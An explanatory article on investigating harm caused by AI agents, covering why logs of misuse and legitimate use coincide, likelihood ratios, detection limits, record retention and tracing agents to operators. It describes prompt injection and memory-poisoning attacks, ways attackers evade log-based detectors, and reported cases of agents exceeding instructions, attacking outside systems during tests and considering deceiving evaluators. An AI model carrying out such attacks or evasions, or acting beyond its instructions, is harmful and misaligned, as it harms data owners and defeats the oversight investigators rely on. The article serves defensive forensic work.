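# Why AI incident forensics fails when misuse and legitimate use produce identical records

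## What an AI agent's records contain and what investigators ask of them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers, databases and code, often without a person directing each step. When an agent's work ends in harm, investigators have to find out what happened, mostly by reading stored records such as query logs, saved prompts and any text the model wrote while it worked. This process, called AI incident forensics, takes most of its methods from older digital forensics. It also inherits a problem that agents make worse. Records can show in great detail what an agent did without showing why, because a person misusing an agent and a person using it properly may produce the same entries.

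The usual definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm must be injury to people or their health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The definition does not mention fault. It covers harm from an agent steered by a thief and from an agent that goes wrong by itself, so calling an event an incident does not identify its cause.

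### One export, six explanations

Suppose a company gives its sales staff an agent that can query the customer database, write files and send messages. One Tuesday afternoon the agent, working through a sales manager's account, exports the whole customer table: 48,000 names, email addresses and phone numbers. The credentials are valid, and the manager's role allows exports. Three weeks later the list turns up for sale on a criminal forum. The database log holds one relevant line:

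`2026-03-10 14:07:22  user=sales_manager  EXPORT customers  rows=48000  status=success`

At least six accounts of the event fit it.

- The export was an authorised task. The manager needed the list for a mailing, and it leaked later from somewhere else, perhaps from the mailing contractor.
- The manager misused the agent, and wanted the list in order to sell it.
- An outsider had stolen the manager's account and gave the agent its orders.
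- The agent fell to a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an agent reads (an email, say) which it follows as if its user had given them.
- The agent exceeded its instructions. The manager asked for a summary of spring sales, and the agent pulled every customer's details along the way and saved them in an open folder.
- Someone made an honest mistake. The manager meant to export one region, or believed that the link to the file was private when anyone could open it.

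The line is the same in all six cases because the database receives only a valid query from a valid account. The line is equally likely under every explanation, so the likelihood ratio between any two is one and the line favours none of them.

A real theft in August 2025 came close to this. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how an attacker used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer databases at Salesforce. (Such a token lets one application into another without a password.) Over at least ten days, the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies. An integration doing its ordinary job could have sent any of the attacker's queries. They counted the rows in the tables for accounts, opportunities,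 users and support cases, then fetched the names and email addresses of active users, then fetched up to 10,000 cases.

The signs of theft were in the connection details recorded with the queries. Many of the network addresses were exits from Tor, an anonymising network, and one of the connecting programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Investigators were partly lucky to have these clues, because the attacker controlled both details and could have used an unremarkable address and a familiar program name. Another name on the list of warning signs belongs to a popular Python library that many legitimate scripts use. Such clues mainly help detect the use of stolen credentials. They do little to distinguish an authorised export from a dishonest, injected or mistaken one, because in all of those cases the company's own agent sends the query from its usual address.

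### The kinds of record

The agent itself produces many more records than the database line, but they survive only if somebody keeps them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would want. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Gruber and Hilgert looked for such records on disk. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each task.

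The most reliable part of an agent's records is the action record, which logs its tool calls, their arguments and results, the times, and the account it used. In OpenClaw, each result repeats the identifier of the call that produced it, so an investigator can match the two. A call that appears in the program's running log but not in the session transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. For the customer export, the action record would show the query and what the agent did next with the file. But the action record has a firm limit. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool log can establish which argument the agent submitted and what came back, while an accompanying explanation from the agent establishes only what the agent wrote.

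The records also include the user prompt, which is the request a person made, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before every session. When someone uses OpenClaw through the messaging service Telegram, the stored request can include the sender's name and account number, which matters if the sender was not the manager.

Material read is everything else that entered the model, such as web pages, emails, files and the results of earlier tool calls. An investigator would look here for a prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories leave out the email's exact content and Copilot's intermediate steps. Ezell and colleagues therefore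 cannot tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognised them and followed them anyway.

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write that intent often appears in the trace before any action reflects it. Their example is an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly, so its output matches that of an agent that never considered deception. Investigators may not get the whole trace. OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers send only summaries.

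The last kind of record is configuration, which covers the model and version, the tools and permissions, and any memory the agent carried over from earlier sessions (Gruber and Hilgert count memory as a separate kind). These settings change over time, and the same request can produce different behaviour a week later. Even with the settings held fixed, Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of standing tasks. The same intention can therefore leave different traces, which adds to the problem that different intentions can leave the same one. OpenClaw also does not store the exact text it assembled for the model at each step, so an investigator with every file on the disk still has to estimate what text the model received.

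### Three questions inside "attribution"

Investigators call the next stage attribution, but they define it differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can be held answerable for it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses it to mean working out which grant of authority an action belonged to. Gruber and Hilgert's definition is more demanding, since it requires comparing what the agent did with what the user "requested, knew, or intended". It helps to ask separately which system acted, who directed it, and with what purpose or belief, because answering one of these questions may not help answer the next.

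Investigators often have trouble telling which system acted. Some companies let an agent log in with a person's credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that every downstream log then looks the same as if the person had done the work by hand. In the customer export, `user=sales_manager` does not establish that an agent took part. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent acting for them.

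The gap is wider between organisations. In 2026 an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then began reconstructing the agent's steps. Meanwhile, OpenAI had noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. Chocron and colleagues write that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

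When agents pass work to one another, the record can omit the person who directed an action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log names B but doesn't show that A started the task. Little is known about how common this is, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

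Mishra and Sharad prove that more careful reading of the same logs will not always close that gap. In their example, one agent working for one user produces five events within a short time: it reads a document, searches a sales channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Sorting these events by time gives one task, sorting by tool gives two, and sorting by trace identifier (the tag that links a request to the calls it sets off) gives five. Nothing in the log favours one sorting over another. In general, if no recorded field depends on which grant of authority an event fell under, then moving events from one grant to another changes no field, so the fields cannot determine the right assignment. (A six-event counterexample printed beside the proof fails because its two sortings produce identical groups, but the proof does not need it.) The remedy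 is to record the grant when the agent acts, and Mishra and Sharad built a gateway that does this for every call that passes through it.

Their gateway does not address purpose, as they acknowledge. In another example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches the customer database, which are both reasonable steps, but then reads the table of employee pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a broad Slack channel. With the grant on record, an investigator can immediately group the four steps and see where the task widened. The investigator still cannot tell whether the cause was an injected instruction, a loose request or the model's own initiative, because the calls would run under the same grant in all three cases.

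Purpose, however, often determines whether an act is misuse. Misuse is the use of an agent for a purpose its user was not entitled to pursue, even if the rules technically permit each step. The manager might want the customer table for a mailing, or might want to sell it. The person, the agent and the 48,000 rows are the same in both cases, and the typed request may well be too. An investigator who is certain about the system and the person therefore still can't tell which purpose the manager had. Belief matters in the same way, since a manager who thought the link was private may have done exactly what a deliberate leaker would have done.

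Chocron and colleagues classify harm as intentional or unintentional by what the operator wanted, and treat the severity of the harm and the operator's responsibility as separate questions. In their hypothetical example, an agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Customers could have received the same messages if the operator had wanted harassment from the start. The OECD's reporting form makes a coarser distinction. Its question about how the AI system relates to the incident offers "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option, so a manager who trusted the agent too much and a manager who used it to steal would fall under the same heading, and only a free-text field could distinguish them.

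The company doesn't need to know what caused the export to respond in the first few days. It will revoke the credentials and warn its customers in any case, and it may be liable whatever the manager had in mind. After that, the right fix depends on the cause. Dismissing the manager makes sense if the manager was stealing, but is unjust if a hidden instruction in an email caused the export. Better email filtering would not stop a dishonest manager.

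When an agent exceeds its instructions, the harmful step may not reflect any person's intent. Gruber and Hilgert therefore sort actions by origin: the user instructed the action directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is inconclusive. Ezell and colleagues classify an agent's failures as errors of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution, and add that these labels describe behaviour without assuming a human-like mind.

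Ordinary software logs were not designed to answer such questions. A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires audit records to establish an event's type, time, location, source and outcome, and the identity of those involved, but not its purpose. With conventional software, investigators could at least infer the immediate intention from button clicks and form submissions, which South treats as a clear, auditable grant of intent. Someone who pressed "export" meant to export, whatever they wanted the file for. An agent starts from less explicit input, such as a voice command, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread, and must infer what the person wants and how much authority they have given it. Investigators have always had to look outside the log for a dishonest employee's motive. With the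 customer export, they may also have to find out whether anyone wanted the table exported.

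## Testing whether the records can tell the explanations apart

An investigator can often work out whether a log could settle the question before reading much of it. The method rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the effect that a piece of evidence should have on the odds between two explanations. (A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.) Call misuse M and legitimate use L, and let R be a record in the log. Then:

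P(M | R) / P(L | R) = P(M) / P(L) × P(R | M) / P(R | L)

The bar means "given", so P(R | M) is the probability of finding the record if the session was misuse. The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of misuse after the investigator has seen the record. The prior odds, P(M) / P(L), are the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. They come from the base rate, which is how common misuse is among all comparable sessions. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under misuse than under legitimate use. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, a ratio of 1/10 divides them by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

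A likelihood ratio of 50 means that the record is 50 times more probable given misuse than given legitimate use. The odds of misuse against legitimate use also depend on the prior odds, so they may not be 50 to 1. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, calls mistaking the ratio for these odds the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, and recommends a standard paragraph in expert reports to warn against it.

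### Two meanings of "identical records"

The claim that misuse and legitimate use leave identical records may mean only that both can produce the same log line, even if one produces it far more often. It may also mean that every possible record is as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. Only in this second case is the likelihood ratio 1 for every record, so that no log can change the prior odds of misuse.

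The customer export shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the company's staff run 100,000 agent sessions in a year and 20 of them are misuse. All 20 leave a full-export line like the manager's, but so do 2,000 legitimate sessions.

| | Full export in the log | No full export | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Legitimate use | 2,000 | 97,980 | 99,980 |

The line appears in 100% of misuse sessions and 2% of legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 50. The prior odds of misuse are 20 to 99,980, or roughly 1 to 5,000, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 100. This matches the table, where 20 of the 2,020 matching sessions, or 1%, are misuse. The record is useful because it narrows the search from 100,000 sessions to 2,020. But it gives no basis for ranking those 2,020 sessions against each other, so an investigator who accused the manager because of the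 line would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

The ratio of 50 is consistent with the ratio of one between the six explanations of the manager's export. All six already include an export, so the line is certain to appear under each of them. An investigator who compares "exported the table to sell it" with "exported the table for legitimate work" starts from odds of 20 to 2,000, and the line does not change them. An investigator who compares misuse with legitimate use in general starts from odds of 1 to 5,000 and multiplies them by 50. Both arrive at odds of 1 to 100.

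To get further, the investigator needs evidence of another kind. Suppose the manager's laptop holds a login to the criminal forum, and that such a login is 100 times more probable for someone who exported the table to sell it than for someone who exported it for a mailing. The odds go from 1 to 100 to 1 to 1, or 50%. Even a ratio of 100, on top of the 50, has only brought the case to a coin toss. (The multiplication also assumes that the ratio of 100 holds among sessions that already contain the export.)

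Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured a case of this kind with real agents. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's stored memory, such as a rule about which address should receive reports. The agent later looks up the rule and emails the data to the attacker, so its tool log shows a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. In the experiments where the agent could get the planted address only through a logged lookup, every successful attack left that sequence. But harmless agents also look things up before sending emails, and in an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions left the same sequence. Even at the low end of that range, a successful attack is only about four times as likely as a harmless session to leave it. If one session in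 a hundred is an attack, at most about 4% of the sessions flagged for this sequence are attacks.

Leong also examined the subset of harmless sessions in which the agent looked something up and then sent it. All of them matched the attack signature, which brings the ratio down to 1. Checking the recipient did not solve the problem. A rule against outside addresses flagged all 129 of the legitimate business emails that went outside the company, and a rule requiring both the signature and an outside address still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the signature as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that recommendation.

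### The best that any analysis could do

A likelihood ratio describes one record, but to judge a whole log, the investigator needs to measure how far apart the two distributions of records are. The usual measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of records under the two explanations. It runs from 0, when the distributions match, to 1, when no record can arise under both explanations. TV equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible records.

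Suppose the company's log also states what the agent did with the file after a full export, with these invented frequencies:

| What the agent did with the file | Legitimate exports | Misuse exports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent it to the mailing contractor | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Left it in a company folder | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Copied it to a personal storage account | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

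The differences add up to 20 points, so TV is 0.1.

TV sets a ceiling on accuracy. Imagine that an investigator gets a pile of sessions, half of them misuse, and has to sort them. Let A be the set of records on which the investigator answers "misuse". The share of right answers is then

½ × P(A | M) + ½ × (1 − P(A | L)) = ½ + ½ × (P(A | M) − P(A | L))

The difference in the last bracket cannot exceed TV, which is the largest such difference for any set, so the best possible accuracy at equal priors is (1 + TV) / 2. In the example that is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the investigator reaches it by answering "misuse" only when the file went to personal storage. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the equivalent statement that the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to at least 1 − TV. The same lecture notes prove that a test which uses only the likelihood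 ratio is as good as any other, in that no rival test can make fewer errors of one kind without making at least as many of the other.

Now suppose the company keeps a simpler log that records only whether the file left the company. Exports to the contractor and to the personal account both count as "left". Legitimate exports leave 70% of the time, and so do misuse exports. TV falls to 0, and nobody working from that log can do better than a coin toss. Software that reads the log receives the same proportions of "left" and "stayed" under both explanations, so it also reaches each verdict equally often under both.

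This is an instance of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. In *Information theory in Lean*, a talk about checking the theorem by computer, Luccioli (2025) says that if we process the data from two sources, "we cannot make them easier to distinguish". Processing here means anything done to the log without using other information about the case, including computing statistics, running a trained classifier, or asking a language model for its opinion. The ceiling on every test of the log still applies, because the whole procedure from log to verdict is itself such a test.

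The theorem limits what the best possible analysis can achieve, but many analyses fall well short of that limit, so improving them can still help. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared the gains from better analysis and from fuller records. The data were 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, its output, or both. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A neural network given only metadata (tool names, response lengths and a short numerical fingerprint of the arguments) scored 0.640. The same kind of network scored 0.917 when given the text of the arguments and responses. Replacing the network with a simpler method based on decision trees raised the score to 0.975. Fuller records therefore added about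 0.28 to the score, and the better method added about 0.06.

However, these attacks changed the text by design. The network caught 37% of attacks when the attacker changed only a tool's input, for instance by swapping one file path for another, and 87% when the attacker changed both input and output. A manager who plans to sell the list doesn't need to change any text.

More data can help where cleverer analysis cannot, but only if misuse and legitimate use produce records with different distributions. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) showed that the best possible detector of machine-written text gets worse as the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text shrinks, with an AUROC below 0.7 once TV is under 0.2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that a detector can look at many samples from the same source. As the number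 of samples grows, the TV between collections of them approaches 1 exponentially fast if the two distributions differ at all, but stays at 0 if they are the same.

For an incident, a sample means another session with the same cause. At the frequencies invented for the exported-file example, an investigator would need more than a hundred independent sessions, either all honest or all dishonest, to raise accuracy from 55% to 95%, but the company has only one export. Single agent sessions are often too short even for automated tools. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used a benchmark whose runs last three to five tool calls, too few to model behaviour, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into artificial sessions of about 51 calls. Their session-level detector began scoring only at the twentieth event.

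### High accuracy and rare misuse

The formula (1 + TV) / 2 assumes that misuse and legitimate use are equally common, which is rarely true. In the table of 100,000 sessions, a full export appears in every misuse session and 2% of legitimate ones, so TV is 0.98 and the best accuracy at equal priors is 99%. A company that tested its log on 50 staged thefts and 50 ordinary sessions could sort 99 of the 100 correctly and wrongly conclude that it had an excellent detector, when only 1% of the matches in the year's actual sessions would be misuse.

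In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through this problem for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so two records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it instead wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

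The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. At the stricter false-alarm rate, if software catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson concludes that such software is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that false alarms should be measured relative to the number of intrusions expected. Some of the detectors with published test results came close to the required rate. Others had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real.

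Axelsson assumed his frequencies, as he acknowledges, and treated all intrusions as one kind. His result holds under other assumptions as long as intrusions are rare. A more serious difference is that his security officer does not know whether anything has happened, whereas a forensic investigator starts from a known harm. The customer list is on sale, so a copy got out somehow. If it includes a customer who signed up on 9 March, the investigator can rule out every export before that date, and each legitimate session ruled out raises the odds that any remaining session was misuse. The investigator should base the prior odds on the sessions that could have supplied the list, while allowing for the possibility that none of them was misuse and the contractor leaked it.

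The base rate is usually a guess, because the company knows only about the misuse it has caught. Undetected misuse looks like legitimate use in the logs, so the company cannot get the true count from them. If 200 rather than 20 of the 2,020 matching sessions were misuse, the probability that any one of them was misuse would be about 10% rather than 1%. An investigator who reports a single probability without that range is claiming to know a base rate that nobody has measured.

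The record is still useful despite the low probability. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the software useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Similarly, an investigator can treat the 2,020 matches as a list of places to look for other evidence, which harms an innocent manager much less than an accusation would.

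### When the records differ slightly

In most cases, the records of misuse and legitimate use probably differ in some way. A dishonest manager may word the request more curtly, or run the export late in the day. A TV of exactly zero is rare outside invented tables. But an investigator can use a difference only if somebody has measured it, and measuring it requires sessions whose true cause is already known.

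*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests software that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers. Its harmless test cases include three "behavioural twins", which run the same scripts as the agents but connect to ordinary web services instead of a language model. The process trees, connections and timing are otherwise identical. If the detector also flags the twin, it was not responding to the AI. A company could build twins for the customer export by having staff run authorised exports and staged thefts with the same account, agent and wording. It could then check whether any field in the log differs. Staff staging a theft may behave differently from real thieves, who have something to lose.

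Such measurements are easy to get wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* used an AI coding agent to run its tests, and in a first run one test started a server that the detector attributed to the coding agent. Zavrak found a larger distortion. The 0.640 for metadata came from testing a network on tasks it had not seen in training. When the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, a metadata-only network scored 0.898, because it had learned which tools went with which task. The 0.917 for content may also be too high, since the harmless sessions came from eight different models and the attacked sessions from only one, and the detector may partly have learned that model's style.

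Researchers can also make records look more separable by leaving out the hard cases. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) scored its detectors against 2,293 negative sessions and dropped another 396 as "structurally ambiguous". In the dropped sessions, a malicious tool ran, but the captured evidence did not match the rule for a successful attack. Dropping them is defensible because nobody could say what the right answer was. But an investigator may well have to judge such a session, and the published scores don't measure how the detectors perform on those.

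If a reliable measurement shows only a small difference between records of misuse and legitimate use, that difference limits how much misuse a detector can catch. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives a bound: the share of misuse caught can be at most the detector's false-positive rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of records. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector catches at most 21% of misuse. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

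TV is an average over all the records that might have turned up, so it can be low even if a few of those records would be revealing. If one dishonest manager in a hundred types "get me the list, I have a buyer" and no honest manager does, that sentence adds only 0.01 to TV, but it is close to decisive when it appears. Reading the log once for such a record is therefore worthwhile even when TV is low. The investigator shouldn't keep analysing the 99 logs without one, though, in the hope of reaching the same certainty.

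Imitation can also remove small differences. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* points out that an adversary can use a language model to mimic human text and so reduce the TV. A dishonest manager can do this more easily, by copying last month's legitimate request in a few seconds. Differences that follow from the misuse itself are harder to remove. Someone who sells the list has to get it to a buyer, which an honest manager has no reason to do. If a log covers where the list went, a difference there deserves more weight than a difference in wording or time of day.

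### A test to apply to a case

The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to do most of this work before they examine anything. They list the observations they might make and assign each a probability under each explanation. They base these probabilities on data if there are any and otherwise on experience, which they must declare. If the likelihood ratio would be close to one for every observation on the list, the method may be unable to address the issue, and they should tell whoever commissioned the work. For an agent's records, the test could work as follows.

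1. Write down the rival explanations and take them in pairs. A log that separates one pair may be useless for another.
2. Before opening the log, list the records it could contain and estimate how often each explanation would produce each of them. Say where the estimates come from.
3. Compare the two columns. If they match, stop analysing that log for that pair and look for a different kind of evidence.
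4. If they differ, ask whether a dishonest user could cheaply produce the innocent record. Give little weight to any difference that such a user could remove.
5. Open the log, take the ratio for the record that is there, and multiply it by the prior odds among comparable sessions. Use a range if nobody knows the base rate.
6. If the record is very improbable under both explanations, consider whether the true explanation is missing from the list.

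The manager's export could be the result of prompt injection or deliberate theft. If the company kept everything the agent read, an injected export should usually come with an email or web page containing the hidden instruction, and a theft by the manager usually should not. Because the expected records differ so much, the investigator should read that material first. A theft and an export for a mailing would leave nearly the same records, and a dishonest manager could easily remove the remaining differences. To tell those two apart, the investigator can stop examining the agent's logs and start asking whether the mailing ever went out.

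## Preserving the records and tracing them to an operator

The manager's list turned up for sale three weeks after the export. During that time, the company, the supplier of the agent's model and the suppliers of its tools may all have been deleting old records on their own schedules. The investigator's first job is therefore to secure the remaining records, many of which belong to other organizations.

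### Which records to ask for

Ezell and colleagues link each type of record to the causes it can reveal: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are in place before the agent gets its task. They include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the program that assembles the model's prompts and carries out its tool calls. Contextual factors come with the task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures, such as misunderstanding a clear request. One incident can involve all three. In a prompt injection, for example, an email contains hidden instructions, the scaffolding fails to filter them out, and the agent follows them.

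| Record | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|
| User prompts, and the web pages, emails and files the agent read | Contextual |
| Tool versions, permissions, settings and errors | Contextual |
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs | System |
| Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, times and identifiers | All three |

One example is a customer support agent that normally looks up a shopper's order history before giving advice. When the order system's request limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. From the conversation alone, the model would seem poor, but the tool's error log would point to the request limit.

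Most of these records belong to the agent's developer or deployer. The user may hold the rest, including the permissions and accounts they gave the agent, their browser settings and the software on their machine. Public incident databases seldom help, because they draw on news articles and voluntary reports, which leave out prompts and reasoning traces.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how little outside investigators can establish. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered the malicious input nor caught the confidential output on its way to an outsider. To go further, they would need the unpublished email and intermediate steps, the reasoning trace, and the change log for Copilot's defences. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but without the change log nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix dealt with the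 cause.

### How long the records last

In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies, or as the law required. On a 30-day schedule, the company in the export example would have nine days left before the records were deleted when the list appeared for sale. The longer period probably wouldn't apply, since a sales manager asking for the customer table doesn't look like a violation. Records of misuse that resembles legitimate work are therefore kept for the shorter period, although that misuse may take the longest to discover.

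OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing by default. These customers have to rely on their own copies. If a customer kept only the database log, the prompts and reasoning trace are lost. Ezell and colleagues accept that this can make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules might prevent some incidents, such as misuse.

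The company should copy its own logs immediately and ask the provider to suspend deletion. The request should include the conversation identifier, which a provider such as OpenAI can use to find the matching logs.

### Keeping the links between records

Investigators can also lose evidence if they copy the records without the table that connects them. Yun and colleagues measured this effect using 96 saved runs from AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank, where three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had worked as banking agents. Half of the runs came from a set in which an attacker tried to add instructions. Before each tool call, the agent was supposed to write a short account of the action and a "Basis" listing the inputs it relied on by labels such as `in-3`. The researchers used a fixed rule to look for one action and one value in each run, usually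 something like an account number. The rule found a suitable value in 64 runs.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators and answered three questions about each value:

- Did it appear in the user's genuine request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent's Basis cite?

In one case, the agent reads a bill, takes the recipient's account number from it and sends the payment, giving `in-3` as its Basis. The tool log shows that the number was in the bill, which answers the second question. To answer the third, the investigator also needs a table stating that `in-3` was the label for the bill. If H is the set of earlier records containing the value, B is the set of labels in the Basis, and m(b) is the record that label b refers to, the answer is

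J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

This is the set of records that contain the value and that the agent also cited. Without the table, m is unknown.

When the researchers withheld the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. In 28 cases, the evidence supplied was not enough to answer the third question, and the right response was to say so. Sonnet did that in two cases and named a source in the other 26, where 22 of its answers matched the full record. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of which matched.

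Nothing in the evidence supplied distinguished Sonnet's 22 matches from the four wrong answers, so the matches should not count as successes. An investigator with the same file could not have known which answers to trust. "The agent cited the bill" was a guess presented as a finding, when a fair statement would have been "the label probably refers to the bill." Such guesses presumably rely on what usually happens, which makes them risky in an investigation. If the account number had been in both the bill and a fraudulent email, a reader who expected the bill would have named the bill. A second opinion would not have exposed the problem either, since in 11 cases Luna and Sonnet made the same unsupported claim and were both right.

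With the table restored, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Replacing the labels with random strings, in case the models were guessing from familiar-looking names, reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. A simple program that only matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table, because it declined to answer whenever a link was missing. Investigators should use such a program rather than a language model for questions this mechanical.

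An earlier experiment on the same 64 cases tested whether the agent's own account of its actions helped the readers find the value. Adding the account to the tool log lowered Luna's correct answers from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

The cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real companies lose them. Even a supported answer establishes only what the agent cited, not why it paid that recipient.

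### Finding the affected runs

A company that runs millions of agent sessions may not know which ones to preserve. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, after Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that their instructions described as simulations. The models had been asked to hack, so a search for hacking commands would have returned the legitimate runs along with the harmful ones. The harmful runs differed in where their commands went, so investigators had to look for signs that a run had reached the real internet.

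Anthropic says its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. To disclose quickly, the company used an AI agent for the search, and it reported three incidents on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

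Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

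Recovering all four incidents is some evidence that the method works, but it is a weak test because they all came from security exercises built by the same outside partner. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no address in its transcript. The review also needs a very low false-alarm rate. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so if the review had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

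### From an agent to an account

Anthropic was searching its own records. The victim of an outside agent sees only what the agent did, while the vendor that hosts the agent's model has logs tied to customer accounts but does not see what happened at the victim's end. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two with a canary, a distinctive signal placed in something the agent will read. The procedure has four steps:

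1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places the canary in a message, web page or file and records when the agent reads it.
2. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. The vendor searches the model inputs it logged in that window.
4. The vendor reviews the matching sessions and their accounts, and warns or suspends the customer or passes the result to the authorities.

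If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be a made-up reference code such as `RMA-7T4Q19`. In the tests, the vendor's search recovered every code planted in a conversation. Codes on web pages sometimes didn't reach the model, because browsing agents often strip or summarise a page first. When another language model extracted the page's content, the best-placed visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

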